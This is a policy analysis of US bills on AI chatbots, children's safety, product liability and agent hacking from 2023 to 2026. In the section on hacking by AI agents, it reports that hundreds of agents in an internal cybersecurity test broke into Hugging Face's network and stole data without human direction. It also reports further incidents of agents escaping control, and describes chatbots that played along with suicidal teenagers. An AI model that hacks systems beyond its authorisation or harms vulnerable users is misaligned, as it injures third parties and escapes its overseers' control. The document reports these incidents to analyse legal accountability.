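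Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the Judiciary Committee's vote on April 30. Hawley talked about Garcia's son and said such deaths "certainly should not happen for profit." He told colleagues that he and the cosponsors could have written a much broader bill and that at times he thought they should have, according to Duball. The vote was unanimous, but K-12 Dive reported that Klobuchar was "dismayed" that the Senate had not put together a package of bills on the use of AI to exploit people online.

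Moore and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 8623, the same day. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. The referral to Energy and Commerce was a problem for the sponsors because that committee already had its own children's package and had chosen a different approach to chatbots.

### The competing bills

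The House passed that package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117. It would require new parental controls for social media, games and messaging as well as chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* records that it would also require a chatbot to remind users every three hours that it is not human. A 16-year-old could still use a romantic AI companion under the bill, but her parents would have more control over that use.

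On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved three more bills on children and AI. The most important is the CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz. It would create family accounts that let parents oversee their children's chatbot use, and teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. Companies would have to put teenagers' accounts on the most protective settings by default. If a child showed signs of suicidal thinking, the company would have to direct her to crisis services and, if she was on a family account, notify her parents.

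That last duty might have helped Adam Raine, whose parents did not know what he was telling ChatGPT. It applies to all chatbots, so nobody has to decide whether a general assistant has become a companion. But a teenager who knows that her parents will get an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot, or switch to an app that the law does not cover. The bill also relies on parents to judge a product they may never have used.

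Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long chatbots remember conversations with them. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that memory deepens a child's emotional attachment. He wanted a 30-day limit that could be extended by another 30 days, but Cruz proposed an amendment to let parents choose a longer period or opt out of automatic deletion. The amendment passed 15 to 13 on party lines, according to LaCasse's *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, but Casper reported that the committee had preserved the cap. LaCasse's account is probably right, because the committee's record lists a Cruz amendment among those adopted and K-12 Dive also reported that parents could opt out. The committee also removed a right for families to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*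 (2026).

A memory limit is a clever alternative to a ban, because a chatbot is less convincing as a boyfriend if it can't recall what a girl told it more than a month ago. The limit would not help a child who reached a crisis within 30 days. The third bill the committee approved covers AI in toys and mostly orders a study and a plan.

| Measure | Approach to minors and chatbots | Furthest stage |
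|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Bans AI companions for minors and requires age checks | Senate calendar, May 11 |
| KIDS Act (Guthrie) | Parental controls and regular notices | Passed the House, June 29 |
| CHATBOT Act (Cruz and Schatz) | Family accounts, parental consent and crisis alerts | Approved in committee, August 5 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (Markey) | Limits on memory, with a choice for parents, and no advertising | Approved in committee, August 5 |
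| SAFE KIDS Act (Curtis and Schiff) | Safety, privacy and parental control duties for chatbot providers | Introduced, June 23 |
| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards and no romantic interactions with children | Introduced, July 30 |

Congress could pass the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act together. The GUARD Act would keep minors off AI companions, and the CHATBOT Act would give parents control over the chatbots minors could still use. But the bills' sponsors disagree about whether parents should be able to let their children use AI companions, and Cruz's committee has more influence over children's online safety bills than Hawley's subcommittee does.

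### The last weeks of the session

The GUARD Act has also been delayed by an older dispute over the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). That bill, sponsored by Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never passed it, and the KIDS Act omits this "duty of care." Blumenthal called the House's revised text "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Members of both chambers have described the duty of care as a red line.

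Shortly before the Senate left for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked it to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which stopped the bill, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). The GUARD Act has far fewer cosponsors than KOSA and restricts speech more directly, so Hawley could expect an objection if he asked for unanimous consent. Without it, he would need several days of floor time from Thune and probably 60 votes.

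The GUARD Act could also pass as part of a package on children's online safety after the elections. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in October that she was still working to get a minimum age for social media into a final bill. She did not know of any negotiations during the recess, though committee staff from the two chambers had met on several issues. With a package, the GUARD Act would not need a separate vote, but the House would have to accept a ban that it left out of its own bill.

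As of early December 2026, the last recorded action on the GUARD Act was its placement on the Senate calendar in May, and H.R. 8623 remained with the two House committees it had been referred to. The sponsors had until January 3 to get the GUARD Act through both chambers.

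## Liability and other bills the senators wrote together or with others

The GUARD Act would not let families sue AI companies, but Hawley has tried to make such lawsuits easier with three other bills. He wrote the first with Blumenthal in June 2023 and joined Durbin on a much broader one in September 2025. In autumn 2026 he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a third, on hacking by AI agents.

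### The Section 230 bill of 2023

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on June 14, 2023, three months before their framework. Blumenthal called it "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI," MeriTalk reported. *S. 1993* (U.S. Senate, 2023) would add one exception and one definition to Section 230. Section 230 would no longer protect an online service from a civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service.

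Section 230 mainly protects a service by barring courts from treating it as the publisher of what someone else wrote. The bill would remove this immunity from claims involving generative AI, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023). The bill would keep a separate protection for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

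The senators' example in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Hawley's office, was deepfakes. If a man used an image app to make a fake nude picture of his neighbor and posted it on a social network, the bill would stop the app's maker from using Section 230 as a defense against her lawsuit. The network could probably still use that defense because it neither used nor provided the AI, but it would lose the defense if he had made the picture with the network's own image generator. Either way, she would still need a law to sue under, such as her state's privacy law, because the bill only removes a defense.

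AI companies may not have had this defense in the first place, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers already doubted whether AI output qualified, so the bill would mostly have confirmed their view. Since the bill might have removed very little protection, it is hard to believe the warning in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, that it "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts." The warning is more plausible for a service that uses AI to handle other people's words, such as a search engine that summarizes restaurant reviews. Section 230 may well protect that service now, and the bill's broad word "involves" could expose it to a suit over a false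 review that a customer wrote.

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. He said it would let parents "go into court, same terms as anybody else," according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Ted Cruz objected, which stopped the bill. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity had also written to Senate leaders to oppose the bill, which it thought would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

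Section 230 has mattered less in chatbot cases than the senators expected. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's death, the company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and did not invoke Section 230.

### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, on September 29, 2025, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Hawley was the only other original sponsor. Blumenthal did not join them, even though his framework had included a right to sue AI companies.

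The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would apply product liability law, the rules under which people sue the makers of faulty goods, to AI. Hawley compared an AI system to a defective toy car in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service, which is subject to different rules. The bill would settle the question for AI by making every AI system a "covered product."

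The bill defines an AI system very broadly, covering any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning, statistics "or other algorithmic or computational methods." A spreadsheet that forecasts a shop's sales would qualify. The breadth seems deliberate, because Durbin and Hawley drew attention to the definition in their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

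An injured person could sue a developer on four grounds, and would have to show in each case that the problem caused the harm.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Special rules |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The developer did not take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | No alternative needed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable" |
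| Failure to warn | The developer did not take reasonable care to warn of a risk it knew of or should have foreseen | No liability for obvious risks, but courts presume that a risk is not obvious to a minor |
| Breach of warranty | The product did not match a specific statement or promise by the developer | The promise can be a description, sample or model |
| Strict liability | The developer sold or distributed the product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition | The developer is liable even if it took "all possible care" |

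The design of a system includes its training data, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors." A developer therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the behavior that hurt someone.

The bill's most far-reaching ground for suing is strict liability, which means liability without fault. In ordinary product law, it works best for manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so most AI cases will be about design. But the bill requires proof of a better design only when the claimant alleges a lack of care. A lawyer who could not think of a better design would sue for strict liability instead, and a court would have to decide what makes a model "defective" if nobody knows how to build a safer one.

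The bill also covers more kinds of harm than product liability law usually does. A claimant could recover for financial loss, damage to her reputation, emotional distress or a highly offensive "distortion" of her behavior, as well as for injury and property damage. If a developer broke a safety statute, a court would have to treat the product as defective with respect to the risks the statute addressed. Obeying the statute would count in the developer's favor but would not guarantee that it won. If both bills introduced that day became law, a developer that cooperated fully with the Energy Department's testers could still lose a lawsuit.

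### Who could sue, and whom

The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties, though the bill does not set an amount. The bill does not list companies among those who can sue, even though the heading of its section on developers refers to "harm to business or consumer." In the earlier GPT-12 example, a patient hurt in the blackout could sue, but the hospital that lost power probably could not.

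The bill distinguishes developers from deployers, who use or operate a system. A deployer that substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it and causes harm, is liable as if it were the developer. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request if the developer is in court and can pay.

The protection disappears when the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. For example, a bakery might use a cheap foreign chatbot to answer customers' questions about allergies. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer about nuts and its developer ignores the lawsuit, the bakery can be liable to the same extent as the developer. The bakery may then try to recover the money from the developer, but that right is worth little against a company the court could not reach. To reduce this problem, the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United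 States who can receive lawsuits, which makes them easier to sue but does not ensure that they pay.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could offer stronger protection. It would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg wrote that this retroactivity raised concerns about fairness and due process. Courts usually let Congress change civil liability for past conduct if it does so explicitly, as this bill does. The fairness concern is harder to answer for a developer that gave away a model years ago and can no longer change it.

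### A family's case, with and without the act

In a hypothetical case, a startup rents a language model from a large lab, turns it into a companion app and advertises the app as "safe for teens." For several weeks, a 15-year-old boy tells the app's chatbot that he wants to hurt himself. The chatbot stays in character and never suggests that he get help, and he ends up in the hospital.

Under the AI LEAD Act, his parents could sue on his behalf on all four grounds. They could argue that the app should have dropped the character and directed him to a crisis line. Other chatbots already do this, which would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative. The startup could not easily claim that the danger was obvious to a 15-year-old. The phrase "safe for teens" might count as a warranty. For strict liability, the family would argue that an app that plays along with a suicidal child is unreasonably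 dangerous. His own four-year period for suing would not start until he turned 18.

The startup would be a developer because it designed the app. The family could also sue the lab as the developer of the underlying model. If the lab's contract had banned companion apps, the lab might avoid strict liability by arguing that the startup's unauthorized changes were the only cause of the harm.

The bill makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused, which combines two opposite rules. If a jury set the damages at $1 million and put 70 percent of the blame on the startup and 30 percent on the lab, but the startup had no money, joint and several liability would normally let the injured child's family collect the full $1 million from the lab. If each company were liable only for its portion, the family would get $300,000. The senators could fix this conflict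 in one sentence.

Garcia sued under Florida law, without any of these provisions, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go forward. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The boy's parents could already use her reasoning against both the startup and the lab.

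They could not rely on Conway's ruling, though, because she decided only that the case could continue, before anyone had proved anything, and her decision does not bind other judges. The companies later settled with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so those cases produced no verdict or appeals ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. A judge in another state could still call the app a service and dismiss the boy's product claims. The AI LEAD Act would settle nationwide whether a chatbot is a product.

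The bill would leave the constitutional question open. The sponsors wrote that it works "without implicating expressive speech," but Congress cannot decide what the First Amendment protects. A company would still argue that words hurt the boy, and his lawyers would have to explain, as Garcia's did, which features of the app caused the harm.

The bill's ban on unfair contract terms might help families more than any other provision. A developer or deployer could not use its terms of service to waive a customer's rights, rule out "any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit its liability. The $100 liability cap that Character Technologies used against Jane Doe would almost certainly be void. The arbitration clause probably would be too. But unlike the senators' training-data bill, this one does not mention arbitration by name, and courts usually enforce such clauses unless Congress clearly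 forbids them.

### Hacking by AI agents

The AI LEAD Act would have done little to help Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into its network in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company, so it probably could not have sued under the act. The claims for defective design and strict liability also depend on the state of a product when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI was running an internal test.

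To convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law on hacking, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person intentionally entered a computer without permission. No human at OpenAI told the agents to break into anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the resulting gap at Hawley's hearing on September 30. He said a report on the incident would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee," according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the CFAA for these cases as the law stands. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported that other legal experts also thought prosecutors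 would face an extremely high burden.

Some lawyers disagree. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) cited the case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university and military computers in 1988 and did damage he had not directed. An appeals court upheld his conviction. The firm also cited a 2021 case in which a court let a car owner's hacking claim proceed after Porsche unintentionally damaged the car with a software update. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to update the car, whereas OpenAI did not intend the entry.

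Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, made a better argument to CyberScoop, that only the first company to lose control of its agents could say it did not know they would behave that way. By October there had been several such incidents. Each break-in strengthens his argument, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that knowing about a risk amounts to intending the intrusion.

In a related case in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected an order blocking an AI company's shopping agent. Amazon had sued the company, Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon's site for users after Amazon had told it to stay away. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court reasoned that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a person gains access to a computer and an agent does not. That person may be the customer when a customer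 sends an agent to buy something, but is much harder to identify when hundreds of agents leave a test on their own.

Hawley said the AI Agent Accountability Act, his bill with Murphy, would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that the criminal hacking law applies to both, Roll Call reported. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes him telling the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." Murphy said executives could also face prison.

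News accounts disagreed about the bill's status at the start of October. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had already introduced it. 葉 (2026) described the bill in the most detail, in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator of an AI agent would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases.

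If that description is right, the standard for developers is lower than "reckless," the word Hawley used. A company that should have known of a risk but didn't is negligent rather than reckless, and US law rarely imprisons people for negligence.

The Hugging Face attack would be a strong case under the developer rule. The researcher Chris Painter told the hearing that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. Because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, it could hardly deny that it should have known about those skills. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The operator rule would be harder to apply to OpenAI, because the company would have had to know in advance that the agents would cause damage.

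### Ohm's case for strict liability

Ohm wanted Congress to impose strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when AI agents kill or seriously injure people or damage critical infrastructure, Liu reported. For other losses, he suggested a new right under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. The act already lets some victims sue, but they have to prove an intentional violation.

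Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage, Tucker reported. That comparison fits a negligence rule, under which the owner pays because he failed to lock the cage. American courts have traditionally made owners of wild animals pay even if they locked the cage, because they chose to keep a dangerous animal. Ohm makes essentially the same argument about AI developers, who choose to build a dangerous system and understand it better than anyone else, and so should pay when precautions fail. Under such a rule, a hospital would not have to prove what went wrong inside a test that only the developer could observe.

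Under Ohm's proposal, Hugging Face would probably have to use the new CFAA right, since the agents stole data but did not hurt anyone. That limit is sensible because strict liability for every unauthorized login could cost more than the harm it prevented.

Ohm testified at the hearing that victims could also sue under existing state law for negligence or a defective product, and that regulators could treat the attacks as unfair business practices. The day before the hearing, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

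### Unclear rules and small developers

Reason argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The danger is greatest for small developers under the AI LEAD Act, which has no exemption for them and no limit on damages. A student who posts a free scheduling tool online would have the same duties as Google as a developer, but without lawyers or insurance. Supporters can reply that product law does not exempt small toymakers, and that an injured child is no better off because the company responsible was small. This reply is more convincing for a startup that sells AI companions to teenagers than for the student, for whom it is weak. Durbin and Hawley could exempt people who give software away without making money from it, and limit the definition of AI to systems that learn from data.

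The other main objection is uncertainty. Courts define "reasonable care" and "unreasonably dangerous" through decisions that take years, and until then developers have to guess what the terms mean. Ohm replied that companies and victims already face uncertainty. He told Liu that without a new law there would be "a lot of confusing case law." He is right that a federal statute would provide a common starting point. But the AI LEAD Act would let states add stronger rules, so it would reduce the confusion less than its sponsors promise.

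Vague rules are a bigger problem in the agent bill because they could put people in prison. Murphy's idea has a precedent in federal food and drug law, which allows courts to convict executives of some violations they did not know about. But that precedent is unusual, and it comes from an industry with much clearer safety standards. Hawley and Murphy could require proof of recklessness for a crime and keep negligence for civil suits. Bailey doubted that amending the CFAA would help at all, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The senators could meet that objection by writing a rule for any software whose maker knows it can break into computers, which would cover a worm like Morris's as well as an AI agent.

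### Layoffs and electricity bills

In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the figures. The bill would not restrict layoffs, and companies might disagree about which ones AI had caused. But it is a far better way to measure job losses than the laboratory tests in the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

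In February 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act to stop data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. It would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the public grid. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. That was probably a different bill, since keeping new data centers off the grid would be a severe restriction.

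## How the agenda changed between 2023 and 2025, and why

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a single regulator for the most powerful AI models. By the end of October 2025, they had instead introduced three bills, each aimed at a different problem. Most of the framework appears in at least one of the bills, but licensing, its first proposal, appears only as something the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress. In the table, "dropped" means a bill has no provision on the subject.

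| Part of the 2023 framework | Training-data bill | AI Risk Evaluation Act | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by an independent body | Dropped | Deferred: the energy secretary must recommend licensing requirements | Dropped |
| Legal accountability | Carried over for personal data and creative work: people can sue | Weakened: a daily fine, but no right to sue | Weakened: attorneys general can sue, but families cannot |
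| National security | Dropped | Weakened: tests for misuse by adversaries, but no export controls | Dropped, apart from a bar on age-check contractors with ties to certain countries |
| Transparency | Weakened: companies name who will receive a person's data, but need not publish their training data | Weakened: developers inform the government on request, but not the public | Carried over in part: chatbots must disclose that they are not human |
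| Consumers and children | Carried over: people control the use of their data | Dropped | Strengthened: no AI companions for minors |

None of the three bills includes the framework's proposals for export controls, watermarks for deepfakes, a right to human review or a public database of serious incidents. The bills also omit the exception to Section 230, though the senators had already tried to pass it separately in 2023.

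The senators' agenda became narrower between 2023 and 2025. They retreated most on licensing, since the AI Risk Evaluation Act would let a developer that cooperates release its model whatever the tests find. On children they became stricter, going from a request for strict limits to a ban with age checks and penalties.

### Who would enforce the bills, and when

Under the framework, the oversight body and injured people would both have brought cases. The 2025 bills separate these roles. Only private plaintiffs could enforce the training-data bill, and only after a company had used their data or work without consent. The Department of Energy would test models mainly before their public release. The US attorney general would be the main enforcer of the GUARD Act, which would require an age check before a person used an AI companion, though usually after the product was on the market.

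If a lab trained a very large model on pirated novels and sold it to teenagers as a companion, then under the three bills the novelists could sue over the use of their books, the attorney general could sue over the sales to teenagers, and the Energy Department could test the model for dangerous abilities. No official would be responsible for the product as a whole, whereas the framework's regulator might have been. But Congress could pass any one of the bills without settling the arguments over the other two.

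None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a company would take on new federal duties without escaping any stricter state ones.

### The reasons the senators gave

When Hawley and Blumenthal announced the three bills, they did not explain why they had left out a licensing system. Their statements support two narrower reasons for the bills they did introduce. Any other explanation is inferred from timing, votes and the texts of the bills.

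Harm to children is the better documented reason. At the September 2025 hearing with bereaved parents, Blumenthal said that chatbot harms needed action separate from the framework, and he later traced the GUARD Act, a bill on AI companions, to that hearing. His statements are direct evidence of why the senators wrote that bill, but they explain little about the other two, one of which the senators had introduced two months before the hearing. They also don't explain why the senators stopped asking for licenses, since they could have introduced a licensing bill alongside the GUARD Act.

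Their other reason was that Congress needed more information. Hawley said the testing bill would let Congress and the public "be better informed about potential risks," Axios reported. In a description shared with Axios, the sponsors contrasted the bill with proposals that "would take a hands-off approach to AI." They therefore presented testing as an alternative to doing nothing, and did not compare it with the licensing system they had proposed two years earlier.

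### A license without a standard

Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain why no licensing bill appeared in the 118th Congress. Nearly 16 months passed between the framework's publication and the end of that Congress, and throughout that time Joe Biden was president, Democrats held the Senate and Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee.

A more likely cause is that the senators never settled what a developer would have to prove to get a license. At their September 2024 hearing, neither Blumenthal nor the one witness who argued for licensing gave a clear standard. A testing program can begin without a pass mark, so the senators could write the AI Risk Evaluation Act without setting that standard. The bill would instead require the energy secretary to recommend standards based on the test results. This explanation is an inference, but the bill's text supports it better than it supports most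 of the alternatives. The explanation also makes the senators' stated wish for more information easier to believe.

Distrust of licensing may also have played a part. Critics argue that a license protects the companies that can afford the lawyers and paperwork, and Brad Smith of Microsoft warned the senators about this in 2023. At the first hearing, in May 2023, before the framework existed, Hawley objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and he suggested letting people sue instead.

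Hawley's objection is the best evidence for this explanation in either senator's own words, but it doesn't show that distrust grew, because it came four months before he put his name to a framework with licensing at the top. His silence on licensing at the 2024 hearing may mean that he had lost interest, or only that he had other questions for the witnesses. His role clearly changed in 2025, when he became the lead sponsor of the pair's AI bills. The training-data bill closely follows his original preference for lawsuits over agencies.

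### The Senate majority and the White House

The change in Senate control made Hawley chair of the crime subcommittee. He held hearings on pirated books and on chatbots that harmed children, topics that suit a crime subcommittee better than the design of a licensing agency does. The senators introduced the training-data bill five days after the first hearing and the GUARD Act six weeks after the second.

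A hearing gives staff a record of evidence and gives the press a reason to cover the bill that follows, so hearings could have shaped the agenda even if neither senator planned it. But this explanation is an inference from timing, and it fits the AI Risk Evaluation Act less well, because testing advanced models has little to do with ordinary crime.

Democratic control had not been enough to produce a law in 2023 either. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer, then majority leader, for doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors. They make a good case that the public should have heard those discussions. It is less clear that openness would have led to a law, since Hawley and Blumenthal held six public hearings in that Congress without getting one passed.

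The change of administration made licensing even harder to achieve. FedScoop described Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, as putting innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of safety rules. The plan called for faster permits for data centers, more energy production and cuts to clean air and water regulations. Two days before its release, Axios wrote that regulating AI technology itself seemed "like a distant goal," and presented this as background to the senators' bill on data and copyright.

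But the plan did direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. A testing bill was therefore much closer to the administration's program than a licensing bill, and that similarity could have helped Hawley win over other Republicans. This is also an inference, since neither senator described the testing bill as a concession to Trump.

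The new administration may well explain why Hawley and Blumenthal deferred licensing, but they still made the program mandatory and included fines. Senators who only wanted to please the White House would have made it voluntary.

### The fight over state laws

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The House had passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Hawley and Blumenthal both voted for the removal, and less than three weeks later they introduced the training-data bill, which protects state law.

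The vote probably favored bills that leave state law in place, because including preemption would have reopened a fight that preemption's supporters had just lost badly. But both senators are former state attorneys general, so they might have protected state law anyway.

The Senate opposed preemption less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz had promoted the moratorium and voted to remove it only after a compromise failed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he was negotiating a new AI bill with Thune and Klobuchar, and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

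Trump returned to the issue with an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt them. The order came six weeks after the senators had introduced the last of their three bills, so it cannot have influenced the original texts. The order might have made the state-law clause easier to keep when Hawley rewrote the GUARD Act in April 2026, because Trump had told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety.

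A House bill is better evidence than the 99–1 vote that preemption became a burden. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that this provision had already caused Trahan significant trouble. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that a shorter bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, limited preemption to three functions. ARI still objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to establish. By December, Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws.

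All of this happened after Hawley and Blumenthal made their choice, so it supports their political judgment but doesn't prove their motive. There is also more state law to defend than in July 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted on the most advanced models, which cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

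AI companies most want a single national rule from Congress, and a sponsor could offer them one in exchange for strict federal duties. The AI Risk Evaluation Act imposes such duties but leaves state law alone, so the companies get nothing in return. That made the bill easier for advocates of state regulation to support and gave the industry one more reason to oppose it.

### What the two committees explain

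Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the GUARD Act only a month apart, which makes the bills' progress unusually easy to compare. The Senate sent the AI Risk Evaluation Act to the Commerce Committee, where neither sponsor sits, and the GUARD Act to the Judiciary Committee, where both do. Judiciary approved the GUARD Act unanimously after six months. Commerce had not acted on the AI Risk Evaluation Act by June 2026, more than eight months after receiving it.

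A sponsor who sits on the committee handling his bill can press the chair for a markup, negotiate with colleagues and offer a new text when the old one runs into trouble, as Hawley did with the GUARD Act. Nobody on the Commerce Committee had the same stake in rescuing the testing bill, and Cruz was working on his own plan.

The training-data bill complicates this account, because it also went to Judiciary with the same two sponsors and had not moved by June 2026 either. In August, the Commerce Committee approved three bills on children and AI. Stan reported that Cruz had cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. The subject seems to have mattered more than the committee, since bills about children advanced in both committees while the senators' bills on training data and model testing advanced in neither.

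There are too few bills to be sure whether a bill's subject or its committee mattered more. Cruz sponsored one of the three bills his committee approved, which gave that bill an advantage whatever its subject. The Senate also assigns bills to committees mainly by subject, so subject and committee nearly always vary together. Sending similar bills on model testing to both committees would be a fairer test, but Senate procedure makes that unlikely.

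Sponsors can try to get around the problem by recruiting a partner from the other committee. In June 2026, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat on Judiciary, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican on Commerce, introduced a bill on children and chatbots together (Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Although the subject was popular, neither committee had approved the bill by the August recess. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill without a partner from Commerce. A partner would probably have helped but would not have guaranteed a vote.

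### Licensing returns in 2026

By September 2026, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were considering a power for the government to block the release of models it judged unsafe, so if licensing was politically impossible in 2025, it did not stay that way for long. According to Stan, who drew on reporting by Reuters, developers would also have had to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could have challenged a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had published no text, and they disagreed about who should test the models. Even so, Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was discussing a stronger power than Hawley and Blumenthal had put in their bill a year earlier.

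Three more proposals followed in November and December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the 2023 framework. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues call "a full-on licensing regime." Independent organizations would do the checking. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal had used the same lesson from social media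 to argue for their framework.

Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which is only partly true. Although the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the administration's prerelease reviews and the White House accord are voluntary, and agreeing to share a model is very different from needing the government's approval.

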